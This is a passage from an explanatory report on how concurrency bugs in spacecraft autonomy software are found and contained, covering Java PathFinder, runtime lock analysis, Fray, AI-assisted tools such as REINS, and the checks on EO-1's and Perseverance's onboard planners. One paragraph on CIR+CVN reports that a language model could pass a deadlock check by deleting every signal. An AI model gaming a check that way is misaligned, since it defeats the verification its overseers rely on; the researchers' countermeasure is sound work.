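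Visser and colleagues report a similar result from industry, where a model checker found 75 errors in the software of Lucent's PathStar access server and the traditional testing team found five. This was a commercial project rather than a controlled experiment, so the two teams may not have had the same time or aims.

### A virtual machine that can go back

Java PathFinder had changed since the group at Ames used it to reproduce the flight deadlock. The first version translated Java into SPIN's language. Visser and colleagues wrote their own Java virtual machine for the second, which executes compiled Java. It can save the complete state of a running program, then return to that state later and run a different thread. It therefore searches the program itself, including libraries whose source code is unavailable.

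The state of a Java program is large because it includes every object, every lock and the point each thread has reached. At first the tool stored each state in full and soon ran out of memory. The developers then put each component in a table and stored a state as a list of table positions. If a step changes one local variable, only the list entry for that method call changes. After further improvements, the tool checked 6,000 to 10,000 states per second, but SPIN was still at least ten times faster.

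A program based on the Remote Agent's fault became a standard example for Java PathFinder. *Using Java PathFinder for Program Understanding and Defect Visualization* prints the last steps of a search that ends with both threads waiting.

Tech Briefs describes the tool as suited to programs of fewer than 10,000 lines, although it has found errors in programs ten times that size. The subsystem that failed on Deep Space 1 had about 10,000 lines, so it would have been near that size limit even if its programmers had written it in Java.

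The K9 experiment showed that model checking still required a lot of work from the user. To reduce the number of states, the researchers had replaced every reading of the clock with an arbitrary choice. The model checking pair soon got an error report, then spent hours establishing that the reported sequence of steps could not happen. They learned only later that there was a real error behind it. They switched to a more realistic clock that started at zero and either stood still or moved forward at each reading. This produced fewer false alarms but left out some possible timings, so it could have hidden real errors.

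### Inferring a fault from a run that went well

Runtime analysis needs much less computing than model checking because it examines only one run. It can still warn of a deadlock or race that did not occur in that run. Havelund's *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs* explains two ways of doing this, both of which track locks. Only one thread can hold a given lock at a time, and any other thread that needs it must wait.

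The first method looks for locks that threads take in opposite orders. Suppose one thread takes the camera's lock and then the database's, while another takes the database's and then the camera's. Both wait forever if they take their first locks at the same moment, but not if one finishes before the other starts. The tool records the order in which each thread takes its locks, compares the records after the run and warns about the conflict even if the threads did not deadlock. It gives no warning if both threads must first take some third lock, because that lock prevents them from taking the other two at the same time.

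The second method, an algorithm called Eraser, looks for data races. For each shared variable, it keeps a set of the locks that every thread using the variable has held. Each time a thread uses the variable, the algorithm removes from the set any lock that the thread does not hold:

new set = old set ∩ locks the thread holds now

If the set becomes empty, no single lock protects the variable, and the tool issues a warning. It makes exceptions for initializing a variable and for variables that threads only read afterward, since these are usually harmless.

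Neither method checks for missed signals. The first would have found no conflict in the Remote Agent's deadlock, because the two threads were waiting for events rather than for each other's locks. JPaX missed the most complex K9 deadlock for the same reason. Only model checking found that deadlock, which was of a type Brat and colleagues call "wait-notify".

The second method flags thread A's unprotected read of the counter in the Java version of the Remote Agent's code, but that read is only a side effect of the mistake. A programmer could remove the warning by making A hold the event's lock just while it reads the counter. The deadlock would remain, because B could still send its signal after A released the lock and before A began to wait.

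Havelund therefore used the warnings to direct a model checker. He added 40 unrelated threads to the two-thread program, which gave it more than 10¹⁶⁰ possible states, far too many to search. Runtime analysis flagged the counter and identified the two threads that used it. Java PathFinder then paused all the other threads, searched only those two and found the deadlock. The whole process took 25 seconds. Pausing the other threads also helped because the tool reported a deadlock only when every thread was stuck, and the 40 extra threads would have kept running.

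### Taking over the scheduler

*SysPro* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 19 known concurrency bugs by running each faulty program repeatedly for two hours. None appeared. A tool that used the bug reports to control the order of events reproduced 18. This supports the view that the Remote Agent's thousands of clean ground runs were weak evidence that it had no such bugs, although the tool had the advantage of starting from reports of known bugs.

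Controlled concurrency testing varies the order in which threads run. A tool runs the real program, chooses which thread runs next, and records its choices so that it can repeat any run that fails. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) present such a tool for Java in *Fray*. Their example is a short program in which a thread can miss a signal and wait forever.

Li and colleagues gave Fray, Java PathFinder and a third tool ten minutes on each of 53 programs with known bugs. Fray found 46 of the bugs and Java PathFinder found 27. The comparison is weak evidence about model checking itself, because they ran Java PathFinder in a random mode instead of its exhaustive one, and it could not run 16 of the programs.

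The tools differed more in which programs they could handle. Fray ran all 2,664 multi-threaded tests that Li and colleagues took from three widely used Java projects, and found 18 bugs, 16 of which the projects' developers had confirmed. One had been in the code for about four years, although the developers already had tests that could trigger it. Java PathFinder could not run any of the 2,664 tests. It has its own virtual machine, so somebody must add each new Java feature to it by hand. *Google Summer of Code 2025 Final Work Product* (Khawaja, 2025) describes five months of work to support features of Java 11 and 17.

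Fray switches threads only where they synchronize, for example when one takes a lock or starts to wait, so it can miss bugs caused by data races. Six of the seven bugs it failed to find were of this kind. It should still be able to produce the Remote Agent's deadlock in the Java version, because the switch that causes the deadlock comes just as thread A is about to enter the wait operation, where Fray can switch.

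### AI agents that propose where to look

Fray chooses among thread orders without regard to what the program is for. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) adds an AI agent that reads the code and forms a hypothesis, such as "if this thread is delayed between these two lines, the other will overwrite its result". The agent lists the few events that must happen in a certain order, and a controlled scheduler tries to produce that order. If the program fails as predicted, the tool saves the run; otherwise, the agent revises its plan or drops the hypothesis. The group at Ames had used much the same method by hand in May 1999.

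On 75 larger programs containing 1,500 planted bugs, REINS found 769 bugs in five hours per program, the best competing tool found 731, and random scheduling found 439. The lead over the best competitor is modest, and no tool found much more than half of the bugs. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better models were available by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, so these figures probably understate what the method can now do.

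REINS also found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects. In one, a request to interrupt a waiting thread gets lost, so the thread never wakes. In another, two threads take the same two locks in opposite orders. When the paper appeared, developers had fixed three of the other four bugs but had not yet confirmed these two.

AI can also write the model for an exhaustive search, the task that took most of the effort in 1997. *CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) proposes a method in which a language model turns a plain-English description into a formal model of the threads, their locks and their signals. A conventional program then checks every order of events in the formal model for deadlocks and lost signals. If the program finds a fault, it returns the exact statements involved, and the language model corrects them.

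Zhang and Liu noticed that a language model could satisfy this check by deleting every signal. No signal could then get lost, but waiting threads would never wake, so they require the user to list outcomes that must remain possible, such as "the worker finishes waiting". They tried the method on nine small patterns. It verifies only a model of the program, so a programmer could still introduce the Remote Agent's fault when writing the code.

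### What has become cheaper

Fray runs developers' existing tests, so it avoids the modeling that took about 12 person-weeks in 1997. Running the 2,664 tests for ten minutes each takes 444 hours of computing, which many machines can share. REINS typically needed about seven minutes to trigger a bug in a small program. For each larger program, it ran for up to five hours and processed up to 153 million tokens (fragments of text), most of them at a reduced price because the system had already processed them.

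The savings are large, but Fray and REINS try only a selection of event orders in the full program, whereas the 1997 analysis with SPIN covered every order in a small model. If Fray and REINS find nothing, a fault may still lie in an order they did not try. They also depend on the test inputs. REINS could not trigger some of the planted bugs because those bugs required particular input data.

People still have to decide what counts as a failure. The K9 testers reported false deadlocks when the rover had finished its plan and was waiting for another, because from outside it looked stuck. Conversely, the Remote Agent's plan had stopped, but its executive still accepted commands from the ground. A tool that looks only for crashes or a complete halt could miss this, so somebody would have to specify that every activity must eventually end. Proofs written by AI also need human judgment, because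 a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows but not that it is the theorem the engineers needed.

Groce, Havelund and colleagues (2008) similarly concluded from work on spacecraft file systems at JPL that, as formal methods made it easier to generate and select tests, judging the results became the main difficulty.

### The case for relying on tests

Formal tools take time to set up, so engineers with deadlines have good reason to be wary of them. The team described in *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models* (2026) had planned a full set of tests derived from its formal design models, but the project ended before these were done, and the team checked its flight code with two simpler tests instead. In the K9 experiment, however, the pair using model checking spent most of their preparation time on the first version and much less on the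 next two. A project that releases its software many times, as the Remote Agent's did, can spread the setup time across those releases.

Scale is a harder problem. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a simulated rover whose developers could not feasibly verify its C++ and Python code directly. They divided the work, using a model checker for the decision-making program, other formal tools for its responses and messages, and monitors to check the system as it ran. Dividing a system makes each check manageable, but somebody has to ensure that the assumptions behind the separate checks are consistent.

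Formal models also contain mistakes. The K9 researchers had marked some stretches of code as uninterruptible to save computing time, but some of the marks were wrong and would have concealed errors. Their program for generating every possible plan left some out, so the model checking pair missed one bug until the last version. One safeguard is to plant known errors and see whether the checker finds them, as Feather did with the Remote Agent's plan checker. *Formal verification of space systems designed with TASTE* (2021) does the same with a model checker for spacecraft designs, testing it on the flap controls of a re-entry vehicle and a simplified rover mission.

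Running the real program as well is a further safeguard. After the experiment, the group at Ames combined the methods for the next version of K9's executive. Java PathFinder generated all plans up to a certain size and the timed requirements each plan implied. The executive then carried out the plans while a monitor checked each run against those requirements. This removed the chore that had discouraged the runtime analysis pair from using DBRover, and it covered the malformed plans that the testers had failed to try.

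## How have later onboard planners been checked and contained?

Since the Remote Agent, two onboard planners have run NASA spacecraft for years, one on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) and one on the Mars rover Perseverance. Their teams gave the planners control in stages and kept some decisions on the ground. People who built the Remote Agent disagree about whether it made such missions easier or harder to approve.

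### The dispute over the experiment's legacy

Ron Garret (formerly Erann Gat), who developed the executive's language, called the flight "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" in *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012). He added that it was "the reason that NASA has not flown an autonomous mission since".

His colleagues had predicted the opposite. Pandu Nayak announced "the dawn of a new era in space exploration" in JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award*. Bernard and colleagues wrote that future missions could use the agent's engines unchanged, and that engineers were already applying its technology to prototypes of a space-based interferometer and a propellant plant.

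Garret's claim is wrong as worded, because onboard software had been running EO-1 around the clock for seven years when he gave his talk in 2012. His narrower claim, that no other interplanetary spacecraft had yet been under fully autonomous control, is better supported. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists the onboard planners that flew before Perseverance's, and all except the Remote Agent flew on satellites in Earth orbit. Perseverance's planner took over in October 2023, 24 years after the Remote Agent, and it decides much less than the Remote Agent did.

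The gap alone does not show that the Remote Agent caused it. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, which covers the EO-1 software up to 2005, names a "cultural" risk that scientists would not want the software on later missions, and states that no project manager would consider flying it before it had been proven in space. Evidently the Remote Agent had not convinced them. But managers who distrusted any unfamiliar software would have behaved the same way, so this is weak support for Garret's explanation.

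EO-1 flew a different planner and a different executive, contrary to the developers' prediction about reuse. Only Livingstone had a direct successor on the satellite. Livingstone 2 joined the satellite's software in September 2004 and detected hardware faults but did not respond to them. According to *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005), it had no model of the planner or the executive and could not have detected a fault in either. The original Livingstone had the same limitation when the Remote Agent deadlocked.

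### Earth Observing-1 and its layers of checks

JPL began testing the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment software on EO-1 in 2003, when the satellite had been in orbit for more than two years. Onboard programs examined images for lava, floods, ice and clouds. If they detected an eruption, the planner, CASPER, could schedule another image of the volcano. If clouds hid the target, the software could discard the image and photograph something else. Ground teams still calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and managed the momentum of the wheels that turned the satellite.

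CASPER is closely related to ASPEN, the planner whose EO-1 model Havelund and colleagues searched with SPIN. CASPER takes a schedule that may contain conflicts, such as two activities that together need too much power, and repairs one conflict at a time by moving, adding or deleting activities. The Remote Agent's planner instead extended an incomplete plan. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) explain in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* that CASPER planned a week in outline and only about the next six hours in detail, because a detailed plan for the whole week would have needed 224 megabytes of memory and CASPER had 32.

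The planner's activities went to an executive called SCL, which turned them into commands and checked each one before sending it to the satellite's ordinary flight software. To decide what each layer should check, specialists in the satellite's subsystems listed the ways in which the new software could do damage. The team then built safeguards against each hazard into as many layers as it reasonably could. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, give two examples:

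| Layer | Hazard: an instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Hazard: sunlight enters an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Checks that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Checks where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
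| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode if it points near the sun with the covers open |

Several layers protect a spacecraft better than one only if they do not share mistakes. On EO-1, the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. This kept the two consistent, but it also copied any error in the model into the checks meant to catch it. An example from Cichy and colleagues shows how this could happen. They write that a calibration needs the instrument's cover open, but the planner's model and the generated check both require it to be closed. This may be only a slip in the paper.

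The flight software was a more independent safeguard, because it already existed and treated commands from the executive like commands from the ground. For ground tests, the team also wrote a safety monitor without any knowledge of the planner's or executive's models. It checked the commands the software issued only for violations of the safety and operating rules. The Remote Agent's testers had similarly checked plans against requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed, but Cichy and colleagues do not say they took the idea from that work.

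Operators could stop the software through the flight software bridge, a program that carried all its commands. The bridge could block those commands, or shut down part or all of the autonomy software. The RAX Manager could cut off the Remote Agent in much the same way. Tran and colleagues mention the Remote Agent only as an earlier system with the same kind of three-layer design, so the similarity may be a coincidence or good practice. EO-1 was also protected by running the new software on the data recorder's processor, not on the one that controlled the satellite.

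### A testing method taken from the Remote Agent

The Remote Agent's influence on EO-1 is clearest in the choice of test cases. JPL described each case with 38 parameters, which allow about 270 billion combinations even if each parameter can only be normal or failed. The team therefore started from an ordinary week of operations and varied the parameters around it. Cichy and colleagues, like JPL, compare this approach to the testing of the Remote Agent's planner.

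With five values per parameter, changing one parameter at a time takes about 150 cases. Testing each pair of values in its own case would take 17,575, because there are 703 pairs of parameters and 25 combinations of values for each pair. JPL planned to reduce that number to fewer than 100 with the all-pairs method, which it credited the Remote Agent's testers with using earlier.

The EO-1 team added tests that drew parameter values at random, mostly near their normal values, and tests that changed the simulated satellite's state during the run, sometimes at moments unrelated to any command. An automated system ran more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months. Before a new version could fly, it had to complete a year of simulated operations on workstations, a month on computers with the flight operating system, and a week on the flight testbeds, with no identified failures.

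The main aim of these tests was safety. Cichy and colleagues write that missing an image would be unfortunate but tolerable, while endangering the satellite would not be. Most of the faults that followed were tolerable by that standard.

### What went wrong on EO-1

In November 2004 the mission adopted the software as its primary operations system. JPL attributes savings of about $1 million a year to the software. By July 2005 the satellite had taken more than 3,000 images under the software's control, and the team had recorded about 25 anomalies in 22 months. The mission lost images in four of them.

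The fault most like the Remote Agent's deadlock occurred in November 2003, during the first attempt to take an image. The recorder's processor had to run a memory-checking task every eight seconds or it would reset itself. A higher-priority task in the new software and the heavy processor load of recording the image together kept the memory check from running, and the processor reset in the middle of the image. The team could not reproduce the fault on the testbed and found the probable cause by reading the code. Like the deadlock, the fault depended on timing that the ground tests had not recreated, although no thread had missed a signal.

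Errors in the models were the most common kind of fault. According to JPL, tests missed many of them because the simulators were built on wrong assumptions about the satellite. In July 2004, for example, EO-1 did not start a scheduled transmission. The executive's model required the right voltage and current readings from the transceiver before it could be switched on, but those readings were valid only once it was on. The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always supplied the "on" readings, so the tests had passed.

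The layers worked well in that case. The executive blocked deletion of the images from the recorder because they had not reached the ground, and operators started the transmission by hand. But a safety check had also caused the problem, since an overly strict rule can stop a spacecraft from doing its job.

The most damaging fault that JPL describes occurred in February 2005. While resolving a conflict between two overlapping images, CASPER left the satellite in an abnormal state that it could not correct. This state conflicted with every later image in the schedule, so CASPER deleted them all, and the mission lost 11 images. Operators noticed only when the expected images did not arrive.

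None of the layers intervened, because each one checked only the commands it received from the layer above. Deleting an image produced no command to reject, and taking no pictures did not endanger the satellite. The Remote Agent's deadlock was the same kind of fault. JPL considered adding a module to detect when the satellite had been in an abnormal state for too long, but decided the change would be too large and patched the planner's scheduling code instead.

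In June 2005, overlapping images again left the satellite in an abnormal state, this time with the instrument covers open. The executive required the covers to be closed before a turn, so it closed them when the next turn was due. This happened to return the satellite to normal. The team then patched the scheduling code a second time.

CASPER stopped running in May 2005. A new ground procedure had deleted the file of goals while the planner was reading it, and code from an outside supplier could not handle the missing file. The satellite missed two scheduled contacts before operators stepped in. CASPER normally sent a counter in its telemetry to show that it was active, but only a person on the ground could respond if the counter was missing. The team could not patch the supplier's code, so they changed the procedure.

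These records come from the software's developers, who had every reason to present it favorably but were unusually frank about its failures. Reich and Chien report that EO-1 used CASPER for more than 12 years, from 2003 to 2017. The detailed list of anomalies covers only the first two years, when faults were probably most frequent.

### Perseverance and a planner that cannot backtrack

Several people who worked on EO-1's software, including Steve Chien, Gregg Rabideau and Daniel Tran, later worked on Perseverance's onboard planner. The planner is part of a larger system called Simple Planner, which the rover has used since October 5, 2023.

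Before then, operators on Earth gave each activity a fixed start time and allowed generously for delays. If a drive ended early, the rover usually sat idle until the next activity, using energy to stay awake. Operators still choose the activities, but now give each one a range of times. The onboard planner picks the actual times, decides when to warm up motors and instruments, and puts the rover to sleep when it has nothing to do. If enough energy is left, it can also add activities that operators marked as optional. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that 96 percent of these ran successfully over more than 300 sols, or Martian days.

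The planner adds activities to its schedule one at a time and never moves one it has already placed, even if that activity takes up time that a later one needs. Operators therefore sometimes have to think about the order in which the planner will consider activities. This approach makes the planner fast and predictable. The team estimated that it would finish in under 30 seconds, compared with 50 to 90 minutes for the Remote Agent's planner.

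The developers also worked out a formula for the planner's running time and proved that the planner always stops, by showing that every part of its procedure does a limited amount of work. In the process, they found that the calculation of a device's warm-up time might not have finished, so they replaced it with a table where the planner looks up the answer.

This design avoids the long searches that had troubled the Remote Agent's testers. However, Reich and Chien attribute it to the rover's slow computer, which the planner shares with other critical software, and do not credit the Remote Agent. The proof shows only that the planner will stop, not that its schedule will be good or safe.

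Running the planner too often could have harmed the rest of the software. The team gave it a high priority so that it would finish quickly, then added a throttle so that it could not keep other programs from running. EO-1's reset in November 2003 had shown the risk of having no such limit, though Reich and Chien do not cite that incident.

### Testing a planner that reschedules sixteen times a day

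As with the Remote Agent, nobody reviews each schedule that Perseverance's planner produces before the rover acts on it. The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or runs off schedule, and at set intervals. In flight it has done this between 5 and 55 times per sol, averaging about 16.

Reich and Chien thought EO-1's style of testing, which varied whole scenarios, was insufficient for a rover, because driving across Mars is less predictable than orbiting Earth and the rover is more complicated than the satellite. They concentrated on testing single abilities, such as waking the rover, sharing heat between activities or responding to fault protection. The team ran 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. It ran most of the formal tests on workstations at eight times normal speed, and used the flight computer or a full copy of the rover where it needed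 more realism.

Perseverance had been on Mars for months when this campaign began in October 2021, and it later supplied hundreds of real plans. The team converted some of them into tests and dropped a planned series of random tests. The Remote Agent's testers, who had underestimated how long turns could take, had no such plans to use because their planner was the first of its kind to fly.

The team used automatic tools to look for errors in the code. It lists these tools as "formal methods", but they included a static analyzer and programs that look for memory errors during a run. Unlike SPIN, which was used in 1997, neither kind of tool explores every order of events. Reich and Chien do not mention using a model checker on the planner.

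After ground tests, the team tried the planner on the rover three times between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff members took training before regular use began. If the planner had proved unreliable, the mission could have gone back to fixed start times. The rover's fault protection remained in place, and the team tested how the planner interacted with it.

By September 25, 2025, according to Chien, the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols. The rover had driven 17.4 kilometers and collected eight rock cores under the planner's control. Apart from a planned break while the sun was between Earth and Mars, the mission had never gone back to the old method. If each plan carried the same independent risk of forcing a return to that method, 384 plans without one would put the risk below about 0.8 percent per plan, with 95 percent confidence. These plans are better evidence than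 the Remote Agent's 3,000 clean runs on the ground because they ran on Mars.

It measures only serious trouble, since the planner did have faults. Reich and Chien count six anomalies in flight by early 2025, when the planner had executed 257 plans, or about one anomaly for every 43 plans. They do not describe the anomalies, so these cannot be compared with those on EO-1. They also do not trace any part of the planner's design or testing to the Remote Agent, which appears only in their list of earlier systems.

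### Two drives planned with generative AI

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth. JPL, which led the demonstration, announced these on January 30 in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) as the first drives on another world planned by AI.

Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark out a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. For these two drives, the model examined images from a Mars orbiter and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model also wrote the commands for the rover.

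Before sending those commands, engineers ran them on JPL's "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were safe and compatible with the flight software, as Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim* reports. The rover then drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second. Its own navigation software still examined the ground ahead and compared possible paths. NASA published a map that shows the planned and actual routes separately.

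In the Remote Agent's terms, this was closer to level 3, where people prepare a plan on the ground, than to level 6, where the planner on board makes it. The AI model stayed on Earth and could not change the route once the rover had received it. Engineers therefore had to show only that these two routes were safe, not that the model would always plan well. They also had time to reject a bad route, which nobody has when a planner on Mars changes its schedule mid-sol.

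A simulation can reveal a hazard only if it represents that hazard correctly, as the EO-1 team learned from its imaginary transceiver. Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often the model would plan a bad route. But as long as engineers test every route before sending it, a bad one that they catch wastes only their time.
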